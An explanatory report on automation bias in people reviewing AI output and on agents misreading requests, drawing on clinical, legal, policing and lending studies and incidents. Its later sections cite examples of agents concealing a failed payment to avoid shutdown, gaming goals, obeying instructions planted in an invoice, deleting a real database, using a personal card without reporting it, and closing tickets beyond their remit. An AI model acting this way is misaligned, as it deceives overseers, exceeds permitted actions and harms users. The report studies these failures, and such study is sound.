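Shaw and Nave's theory of "cognitive surrender" describes people adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They expect this particularly when the output is fluent, confident and easy to obtain. In their study, access to a chatbot made participants more confident. Those with access rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it, even though the chatbot was set to give wrong answers about half the time.

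But Shaw and Nave's experiment didn't test fluency, because every participant with the chatbot got polished answers. Testing it would have required another group to receive the same wrong answers in clumsy or hesitant prose. Fluency is still a plausible cause, but it has less direct evidence than the others.

Their claim that surrender goes deeper than automation bias is also hard to assess. They describe surrender as ceasing to deliberate at all, and automation bias as making particular errors. Someone who thought for a few seconds and decided that the chatbot was probably right would give the same wrong answer as someone who didn't think at all, so how often people followed the chatbot can't distinguish between the two.

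There is better evidence that current models' wrong answers can look much like right ones. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic short questions that most people find easy, and used another model to classify the mistakes. That model classified 40% of the failures as off by one or wrong in a single element, and a second model classified 32% of them that way. In 42 cases, most or all from smaller models, the response worked out the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer, so a reviewer who read only the working would have found nothing wrong.

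The wording usually didn't reveal the mistakes either. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues didn't count how often the models hedged when they were right, so a reviewer can't assume that a model's hesitation or confidence indicates whether its answer is right.

### Why better systems can make review worse

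Kelly and colleagues designed their exam to measure how consistently a model answers easy questions correctly. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in a group differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models got between 96% and 98% of questions right on a single try.

The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. If a model answered question j correctly cⱼ times out of six, its score for the group is

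Π C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from n, and Π multiplies the scores for the four questions together. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six gets only 5/15, or one third, for that question. On this measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%.

A person trying out an agent usually sees something close to a single try. A manager might give it one expense claim, find the result correct and hand over the rest. But she needs to know how it will do on many similar claims, week after week, and one success is little evidence of that. In the exam, even success on a similar question was weak evidence. In most groups of four similar questions where one of the twelve best models failed at all, it failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time.

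The reviewer can't rely on her own sense of what is difficult, either. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but easily counted objects and read text in images, which were among the models' weakest tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same unevenness and adds that AI systems struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. A reviewer who has watched an agent handle a difficult tax rule is unlikely to check whether it counted the receipts correctly.

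The exam doesn't provide an error rate for office work, because Kelly and colleagues picked questions that at least one model had already failed, and the models had no tools. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. The study also didn't examine reviewers. The results matter here because they describe a system that is nearly always right and occasionally wrong in unexpected places, and each of the causes above makes such a system hard to review. People come to trust its steady record and have little reason to check for themselves, and its rare errors are well written.

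Better systems still usually mean that fewer errors get through overall. Wolfe's miss rates can illustrate this, though they were measured with pictures. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, half of them wrong, and misses 7% of the errors, so 35 get through. If a better system makes only 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and she misses 30% of them, 3 get through. The organisation is much better off, even though she catches a smaller share of the errors.

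If the organisation assumes that she still catches errors as well as she used to, it will expect fewer than one error in 1,000 outputs to get past her, when the real number is three. It might therefore let the agent make larger payments, or give her several times as many outputs to check.

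## How automation bias shows up in professional work

Employers rarely know how often their staff approve wrong outputs, because unnoticed errors aren't recorded. Most measurements of automation bias therefore come from experiments in which researchers deliberately give professionals, many of them doctors, wrong advice. These experiments usually include far more errors than a good system would make, so their results are a better guide to how people respond to a wrong output than to how many wrong outputs they approve in an ordinary week.

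### Doctors given wrong advice

Clinical decision support systems are programs that suggest diagnoses, tests or drugs. Goddard and colleagues pooled studies of these systems and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if doctors working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, the same review found that clinicians gave up correct decisions for wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time.

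Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but really chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

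| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists with different levels of experience scored about the same when the suggestion was right. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly.

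The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because every mammogram came with a suggestion and the radiologists might have scored less than 80% without one. If so, part of the gap comes from the benefit of right suggestions. The table also shows some under-reliance. When the suggestion was right, all three groups still gave a wrong rating on about one mammogram in five. Sánchez adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

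In another experiment, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. Among cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share the readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These misses are omission errors, like those in Skitka's experiment. Ten readers is a small sample, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

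Less experienced staff also seem more vulnerable in other studies. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often. It also describes a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than with none. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable, but the researchers probably measured a tenfold rise in the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

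Machines that record the heart's electrical activity often print an automatic interpretation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study from actual patient care in which these machines had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs.

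A system can be worth using even if people sometimes follow its mistakes. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 under the usual arrangement of two readers. Sánchez reports that the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher detection rate didn't bring more false alarms. The radiologists may have missed some cancers because the AI missed them, but they still found more overall.

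### Doctors using language models

There are fewer experiments with language models, and their results are mixed. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians, all trained in AI. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given the model's unaltered suggestions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses generated by a model significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The improvement was much smaller when the model's responses were biased. The quality of a model's output therefore matters more for junior doctors than for specialists.

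Other physicians appear to have used a model too little. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases and let a randomly chosen group use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians who copied good answers from it should have done much better than 76%, so uncritical acceptance can't have been the main problem. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but they didn't test these explanations.

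Access to a model can still help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks.

A trial with real patients found no sign that doctors were copying from a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without help from the chatbot, PreA. A classifier trained to tell the two kinds of note apart did little better than guessing, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment plans.

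This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But automation bias can occur without it, since a doctor might accept one wrong suggestion in a note that is otherwise her own work. And if the chatbot usually suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, their notes would look much the same whether or not they relied on it. To measure automation bias directly, the researchers would have needed to know which suggestions were wrong and what the doctors did with them.

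### Doctors who reject right advice

The most substantial evidence of under-reliance comes from *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026), which combined six diagnostic studies of more than 300 medical professionals. The participants examined knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and videos of the gut. Each participant gave a diagnosis, saw advice from an AI that was right about 80% of the time, and then gave a final diagnosis.

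The researchers coded each case with three digits, for the first diagnosis, the advice and the final diagnosis, using 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A case coded 100 is one in which a doctor gave up a right diagnosis for wrong advice, and in a case coded 101 she kept it. Their measure of automation bias compares the two:

AB = log [ (N₁₀₀ / (N − N₁₀₀)) / (N₁₀₁ / (N − N₁₀₁)) ]

N is the total number of cases, and N₁₀₀ and N₁₀₁ are the numbers of cases coded 100 and 101. A negative value means doctors kept a correct diagnosis more often than they abandoned it. The pooled value was −1.5, so the odds of following wrong advice were about a fifth of the odds of resisting it.

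A matching measure compares cases in which doctors kept a wrong diagnosis despite right advice (010) with cases in which they switched to the right one (011). Its pooled value was 0.7, so the odds of keeping the wrong diagnosis were about twice the odds of correcting it. Cabitza and colleagues also report slightly different pooled values, −1.83 and 0.56, that support the same conclusion. Overall, doctors kept their first diagnosis in 72% of the cases where the AI disagreed. Schemmer's participants, who judged hotel reviews, also ignored right advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

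The averages combine studies with somewhat different results. The seven orthopaedic specialists who read spinal X-rays were more likely to correct a wrong diagnosis than to keep it. Radiologists reading knee scans were the most likely to keep their first answer, and did so in 87% of disagreements.

Cabitza and colleagues also calculated that reliance was appropriate in only 28% of cases, but their measure is stricter than it sounds. The AI agreed with the doctor's first diagnosis in nearly three quarters of cases. When both were right, the researchers counted her reliance as appropriate only if her confidence increased. A doctor who was already certain, and stayed certain, therefore lowered the score without doing anything wrong. The figures for cases where the AI and the doctor first disagreed are more informative.

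The order probably matters too. These doctors had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the advice, and people tend to defend an answer they have given. Someone who reviews an agent's work normally sees the finished output first, so these studies are not good evidence that reviewers are more likely to reject good work than to accept bad work.

### Public officials, recruiters and lenders

Doctors in these experiments usually have to find the correct diagnosis. Officials and recruiters often have to predict how a person will perform, and their opinions about people can influence whether they accept advice.

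In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias using predictions of teachers' performance. Participants saw a prediction that other evidence contradicted. Those who thought it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who thought it came from a human expert, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that there was no automation bias. But in the second experiment, participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

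The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective acceptance of advice either. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

Their test for automation bias is stricter than the one most medical studies use. By this test, people are biased only if they trust a machine more than a human expert, so people who follow both too readily would pass. Physicians may follow both too readily. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced their accuracy by similar amounts whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The distinction matters little in practice to an organisation that uses agents, because a reviewer who trusts an agent too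 readily can approve a wrong payment whether or not they would trust a human expert as much.

Police officers also seem to accept advice selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and adding explanations had no effect on their trust. An officer who behaves like this will catch some of a system's mistakes, but not the ones she would have made herself.

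*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well at the addition or repaid more.

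Some professionals decided alone, and others saw grades from one of two AI models. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" model used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants mostly didn't follow the AI's advice. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model, but those with AI earned no more than those without. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

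Yet the generic model changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians. Despite the warning, they were equally likely to follow either model. An AI can therefore make people's decisions discriminatory even when it influences them too little to improve those decisions. A manager who saw only a high override rate could easily think that oversight was working.

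The evidence on selective acceptance is weaker here. Gaudeul and colleagues write that participants overrode the fair model in favour of applicants they preferred. But participants' preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as without one, so the AI doesn't seem to have increased the influence of those preferences.

Half of the participants worked in banking, and their reluctance to follow the AI contrasts with some American bankers' worry about automation bias. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services, asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports that 34% chose automation bias, 27% misaligned incentives, 21% a skills gap and 17% "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval.

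The poll measures opinion, so it can't establish how often bankers approve wrong outputs, and two thirds of the respondents thought something else was a greater risk. The bankers in the experiment had a clear warning about one of the models and only 12 decisions to make. Someone who approves an agent's loan documents every day may behave differently.

### Researchers choosing what to read

Researchers who review the literature often begin by reading thousands of abstracts and discarding the irrelevant ones. This screening closely resembles the work that organisations give to agents, with a person checking each decision.

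*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study from Utrecht University, tested how an AI's opinion affects people's decisions about whether to include an abstract. The 977 participants were Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees and Western professionals. Some saw AI recommendations to include abstracts, some saw the AI disapprove of them, and the rest had no AI input. Every participant also judged abstracts labelled with a prestigious journal, a less prestigious one or none.

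The AI's opinion strongly shifted decisions in all three samples. The journal's name had little effect, except that participants were more likely to wrongly include an irrelevant abstract if it was labelled with a prestigious journal. Participants had the abstract in front of them, so they could have judged its relevance without either cue.

These results come from a different comparison than the Dutch results on teachers, which may be why the two seem to conflict. The Utrecht experiment compared an AI's opinion with no opinion, so a colleague's recommendation might have had the same effect. An AI's disapproval may also do more damage than its approval in this kind of work, because someone will probably read a wrongly included paper later and discard it, whereas a wrongly excluded paper may never come up again.

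### Mistakes that reached patients, a court and the police

Incidents show in detail how a mistake got past people whose job was to notice it, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counts the outputs that people checked properly.

PSQH describes a hospital error that began when a pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the ordering system instead of Dilantin, which prevents seizures. A nurse later saw that the display on the drug cabinet didn't match a handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, but trusted the display. Her mistake is a clear case of the strong form of automation bias.

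In Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and put decisions it had invented into a court filing, according to Judge P. Kevin Castel's June 2023 order. Schwartz had searched for one of the cases and failed to find it, but assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. His colleague Peter LoDuca read the filing for flow and grammar and signed it without looking up any of the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

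Unlike Schwartz, LoDuca didn't know that ChatGPT had produced the research. His mistake was to rely on a colleague he had worked with for many years. Organisations could face the same problem if one employee checks an agent's work carelessly and passes it to a second, who assumes that the first has verified it.

The policing case is less straightforward than many reports suggest. On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham followed a West Midlands Police recommendation and advised Aston Villa football club to give no tickets to Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters for a match in November. A written police report for the group's next meeting, on 24 October, stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place.

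Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, gives the official findings so far in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). He writes that the chief constable of West Midlands Police denied that staff had used AI for the report, but another interviewee told inspectors that the false match came from a Microsoft Copilot search. The chief constable later admitted this in a letter to MPs, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

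OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) treats the invented match as a cause of the ban, but the report containing the match came eight days after the group's decision. The spoken briefings before the decision didn't include it either. Cooke thinks the commanders who recommended the ban would already have had the later report's errors in mind, so the match may have had some influence, but it can hardly have been the main reason.

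It is also unclear whether this was automation bias. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report, and the interviewee blamed Copilot only for the false match. For example, the report said 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, but Dutch police told the inspectors they had deployed 1,200. People who let errors like that through might have missed a false match from any source. Cooke attributes the way the force presented its case against the fans to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. He also found that some of the material had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, whose checks might have caught the mistake. In August 2026, the police complaints watchdog for England and Wales announced that it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member over the ban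 (IOPC, 2026).

### Why the results differ

One reason for the spread is that some advice is much easier to check. Sánchez hypothesises that AI helps with mammograms because a reader can inspect a marked area with little effort, while checking a model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This fits other evidence. In a randomised experiment described in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct wrong labels if a correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

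Expertise in the subject protects people to some extent. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the beginners, but they still accepted many. The specialists in blood diseases also needed little help from the model. If an organisation assigns reviews to its most junior staff because the agent has already done the difficult part, it is choosing the people most likely to accept the agent's mistakes.

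But experts also have firm opinions, which helped Cabitza's doctors resist wrong advice and made them ignore right advice. Selten's police officers accepted the recommendations that matched their opinions. Reviewers may therefore be most likely to miss an agent's mistake when it is what they expected to see.

Goddard and colleagues say that emphasising people's accountability may reduce automation bias. Accountability alone is not enough, since LoDuca had signed his name to a court document. What people think they are accountable for also matters. In follow-up interviews, participants in the experiment on hiring and lending saw themselves as representing their employer, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A bank employee whose manager judges her by how many files she clears has a similar reason to approve them quickly.

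The interface can also change the result. Goddard and colleagues found that it depended on where advice appeared on the screen, whether the system updated its stated confidence, and whether it offered information or recommended a decision. The timing of advice may matter even more. The doctors in Cabitza's study gave their own diagnosis first and mostly resisted wrong advice, while the radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a suggestion with each image and often followed it. The tasks and error rates also differed, so timing alone can't explain the difference. Still, a person who approves an agent's finished work is in much the same position as Dratsch's radiologists.

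## What semantic misalignment is

Semantic misalignment happens between the agent and the person who gave it the job, before a reviewer checks the work. Automation bias is a failure in that later check. The term "semantic misalignment" is recent, and people use it in two senses.

In *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, an article about the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), Benjamin Larsen uses "semantic misalignment" to describe two agents interpreting the same instruction differently, which can lead to conflicting actions or duplicated effort. For example, if a company tells two agents to deal with customers who pay late, one might offer these customers more time while the other passes their names to a debt collector.

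In the second sense, which matters more to most reviewers, the misalignment is between an agent and the person who instructs it. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) uses similar language in its study of systems that work from written descriptions of planning problems. It tests "semantic alignment" by comparing the problem a system recovers from an ambiguous description with the intended one.

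The two senses are related because when two agents act on different readings of one instruction, at least one has usually departed from what the person meant. But two agents can share a wrong reading, so their agreement is weak evidence that either has understood the request.

Stated exactly, semantic misalignment in the second sense is a difference between what a request meant to the person who made it, at the time she made it, and the reading on which an agent acted, where the difference is large enough to matter. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, expresses the same idea in symbols for misunderstandings in general:

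d(M, M̂) ≥ τ

M is the meaning the speaker wanted to convey, M̂ is the meaning the listener arrived at, and d measures how far apart they are. τ is the threshold at which the difference would lead the listener to an action, commitment or conclusion other than the one the speaker wanted. Abbaschian doesn't specify how to calculate d, so a reviewer can't use the formula to score an agent's work, but it can help them decide which differences count as misalignment.

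If an agent sorts a table differently from how its user pictured it, but she doesn't care about the order, the difference is below the threshold. A difference above the threshold counts as semantic misalignment even if nobody notices it. It also counts if the user caused it, as in the job where the request mixed up the destinations of two sets of news articles. Ambiguity alone doesn't count, since an agent may still interpret an ambiguous request correctly. Disagreement doesn't count either, such as when an agent understands an instruction but refuses it.

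### What a request leaves unsaid

People routinely mean more than they say. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagines someone asking how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank. The other person replies that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker doesn't say why the friend might go to prison, so the listener has to work out what the speaker meant, perhaps that the friend might be tempted to steal.

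Requests often work the same way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Paul Grice, someone asks, "Could you close the door?" The words form a question, but the listener closes the door instead of answering yes.

Even what a person has said can depend on the situation. Grice points out that to know what someone has said with "He is in the grip of a vice", a listener must know who "he" is, when the speaker said it, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool. An agent needs the same kind of information to understand the request "Send him the latest version".

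Grice argues that people understand each other by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the purpose requires. He gives the example of someone mending a car who needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. The same assumption can mislead a listener. If a manager asks for a flight and doesn't mention the price, a listener could reasonably conclude that price doesn't matter. But she may have left it out because everyone in her office knows the limit.

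Some gaps come from ambiguous words, such as "new" in the request about customer reviews, or "soon", which has no fixed length. Others come from underspecification, where a request leaves open a choice that affects whether the user gets what they wanted. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) treat ambiguity as a property of language, while underspecification depends on both the request and its context. For example, "Book my flight to Washington" has a clear meaning but doesn't specify an airport. If the company's travel policy names one and the agent can read the policy, that choice is no longer open.

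A request to change something can leave open what to do, what to do it to, and how far the change may reach. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how clearly instructions specified these three things in 69 software maintenance tasks, from fully explicit instructions to vague ones such as deleting "the old one". In the runs where an agent acted, it affected the wrong object or went further than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Most of the instructions were vague by design, and the agents didn't have to ask for approval, so the error rate in ordinary work could be very different.

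Ji and colleagues also describe a 2026 incident at a company called PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a test version of a system when it deleted the company's real database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses the company served. The user had meant the agent to stay within the test version, but the instruction didn't enforce that.

Language models often commit to one reading of an underspecified request instead of asking what the user meant, as Li, Wu and Meng report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026). Prompting them to ask didn't solve the problem, because they then either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

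People also leave limits out of their instructions. *SPEAR* (2026), which proposes principles for how people and agents should work together, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The agent finds that the company's payment account has expired, so it pays with the user's personal card, which is saved on the booking page. It then reports that the job is done but doesn't mention the card.

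The user never said that the company should pay, and she may not have thought about it. This goes slightly beyond Grice's examples, in which the speaker means what he leaves unsaid. But she would have known the answer if the agent had asked, and that is a reasonable test of whether a limit was part of what she meant. A company rule she had never heard of would fail this test, so an agent that broke it would have done something wrong without misreading her.

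In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such omissions. They wrote complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, then produced versions in which the goal, the background information or the limits were vague or missing. Agents running on five models attempted every version. When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask a question and the researchers didn't reply. When the limits were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the limits fell by 73.0 points.

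In half of these versions the instructions left out the limits, so the last figure doesn't measure how badly agents read. It does suggest that reviewers should expect an agent to finish the work in most cases where the user forgets to state a limit, and often to break that limit. When the user forgets to state the goal properly, the agent often leaves the work unfinished, which is easy to see.

Other misreadings come from terms that two departments define differently. A sales team might call anyone with a signed contract an "active customer", while the finance team might count only customers who have paid an invoice in the past year. Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to email all active customers, and the agent uses the "Active" column in the finance database. Some of her newest customers will not receive the email because they have not paid an invoice yet. The term seems clear to each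 department, so the manager sees no reason to explain it. She has overestimated her common ground with the agent, meaning what they both know and know that they share.

### Wrong tool, wrong value, wrong reading

She and her colleagues built software that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, and they divide misaligned actions into three levels. At the tool level, the agent chooses the wrong tool. For example, a user asks it to request $30 from Daniel, and it proposes to send him money instead. At the parameter level, the agent chooses the right tool but gives it a wrong value, such as $300 when the user said $30.

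Semantic misalignment occurs at the interpretation level when a user's instruction has several plausible readings and the agent picks one without good grounds. In one example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent takes this to mean it should pay overdue tickets. It could instead have declined the request, told the user about it or asked for confirmation.

The software looks for evidence to support each part of a proposed action. The evidence can come from the user's request, the tools' documentation or the results of earlier steps. A value doesn't have to appear there word for word, so $1,700 is acceptable if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. An action is admissible if its tool and its values both have this support. To pass the interpretation check, it must also be the only admissible action:

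InterpProven(t, a) = ¬∃ (t′, a′) ≠ (t, a) : Admissible(t′, a′)

Here t is the tool and a is the set of values the agent gives it. The formula means that no other combination of tool and values is admissible for that step. Paying the tickets fails this check because declining the request would also have been admissible.

The interpretation level is closest to semantic misalignment, but She and colleagues count an unjustified guess as misaligned even if it happens to be right. If the user did want the tickets paid, the agent acted on the meaning she intended, so there was no semantic misalignment. But the agent was lucky and may guess wrongly next time.

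Errors at the other two levels count as semantic misalignment only if they came from a misreading. An agent that enters $300 has almost certainly made a slip, since no sensible reading of "$30" means $300. An agent that sends money to Daniel may have misread "request", or it may have understood it and called the wrong tool.

People seem able to apply these categories fairly consistently. Two of the researchers separately labelled 188 recorded runs, mostly based on requests with missing information, and disagreed on only eight. But the runs averaged about two steps, and longer ones would probably be harder to judge.

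When the researchers just gave language models the definitions and asked whether an action was misaligned, the models missed an average of 44.3% of the misaligned runs in this collection. The average was 2.1% when the software checked the three levels separately. In a second collection, which didn't focus on vague requests, checking the levels separately lowered the rate less, from 32.4% to 18.7%.

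The method also has two limits that matter for office work. It can't check text that the agent composes, such as the body of an email, because the words have no single source. And it relies on the agent's own plan, so each step can appear justified even if the plan is based on a misreading of the request.

### Failures that look similar

Several other failures can produce work that the user didn't want. Suppose a manager asks an agent to pay the invoices that are due:

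| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Semantic misalignment | The manager means invoices due today, but the agent pays everything due this month. |
| Invented fact | The agent makes up a missing account number. |
| Faulty execution | The agent selects the right invoices but pays one of them twice. |
| Exploiting the letter of a goal | The manager wants no unpaid invoices by Friday, so the agent cancels the difficult ones. |
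| Pursuing a goal of the system's own | The agent conceals a failed payment to avoid being shut down. |
| Hidden malicious instruction | An invoice contains text telling the agent to pay a different account, and it obeys. |

A reviewer can discover an invented account number by checking the supplier's records, without asking the manager what she meant. Faulty execution can be harder to distinguish from a misreading of her request. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, counts an action as aligned if it is a genuine attempt to advance the user's goal, even if it fails. But a reviewer can't always tell what an agent was attempting.

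In the customer-reviews job, the agent may have misread "new", or it may have understood the word and then failed to remove the duplicates. The sheet would look the same either way. A reviewer can reject the sheet without knowing the cause, but rewording the request would help only if the agent had misread the word.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other cyber security agencies across five countries, gives an example of an agent exploiting the letter of its goal. An agent told to maximise a system's running time disables security updates because they require restarts. The guidance calls this specification gaming and lists misinterpreting human intent as a related but separate risk. The same action could come from an agent that knows what people want and takes the loophole anyway, or from one that doesn't realise the updates matter.

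In writing on AI safety, "misalignment" often refers to systems that pursue goals of their own, sometimes by deceiving people. She and colleagues set such behaviour aside and study agents that misunderstand a request or make unjustified assumptions about it. The word "semantic" limits the term to these failures, because an agent that hides its actions to avoid a shutdown may still have understood its instructions.

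Hidden instructions are a different problem because they come from someone other than the manager. An agent that obeys text planted in an invoice has followed an outsider's request, however well it understood the manager's. The remedy is to stop the agent from treating documents as instructions, which a clearer request from the manager wouldn't do.

### Where the definition is hard to apply

Sometimes the user has no settled intention. A manager might ask for a summary of last quarter's complaints without having considered whether to group them by product or region. Abbaschian calls this intent underspecification and treats it as a cause of misunderstanding, but it doesn't fit the formula well, because M̂ can't differ from an M that doesn't exist.

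It makes more sense to look at what she had already decided. If she had no view on how to group the complaints, an agent that groups them by region hasn't misread her, even if she dislikes the result. But if she wanted the summary to help her decide which product to fix first, and the agent could have known that, then an agent that groups by region has missed her purpose. In either case, the agent would do well to tell her that it chose the grouping.

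A user may also change her mind, often when she sees the result. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* that software developers often do this. The agent hasn't misread the original request if it did what she meant at the time. If she tells it about the change and it carries on as before, it has mishandled the new instruction.

This is hard to judge afterwards, because she may sincerely believe she wanted the second version all along. Abbaschian therefore requires observable evidence of what a speaker meant, such as a correction, a clarification or a later action. A note of the request's purpose, written before the agent starts, would be better evidence than her memory after she sees the output.

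In a third case, the agent's reading serves the user better than her own. A manager asks for the cheapest flight, meaning the lowest fare. The agent compares fares with baggage included and books a ticket that costs her less overall. She is delighted, but the agent acted on a reading she didn't intend, so this is semantic misalignment with a good result.

If the request or its context made clear that she wanted to save money, the agent understood her correctly even though it didn't follow her exact words. Otherwise, it replaced her decision with its own without giving her a chance to object, when it could have offered the other ticket and let her choose. A reviewer who approves such substitutions because they turn out well will find it harder to explain why the next one is unacceptable.

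An agent can also cause harm when its literal reading of an instruction is correct. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security update on the company's devices and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which could help investigators trace an attack. It correctly understands that the employee wants them gone. The failure is that its permissions let it delete logs at the request of someone outside the IT team.

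If an honest employee had used the same words to mean that the agent should archive old entries, deleting the logs would have been a misreading. The request and the action would be the same in both cases, and only what the person meant would differ.

### The drafting agent that closed tickets

The Government of Canada's guide includes an illustrative case that is hard to classify. A department uses an agent to draft replies to the public and route their cases to the right staff. Its designers intend it only to write drafts. When the number of cases surges, the agent starts triggering ticket closures after drafting replies. Some people receive incomplete service, and employees have to reopen their cases.

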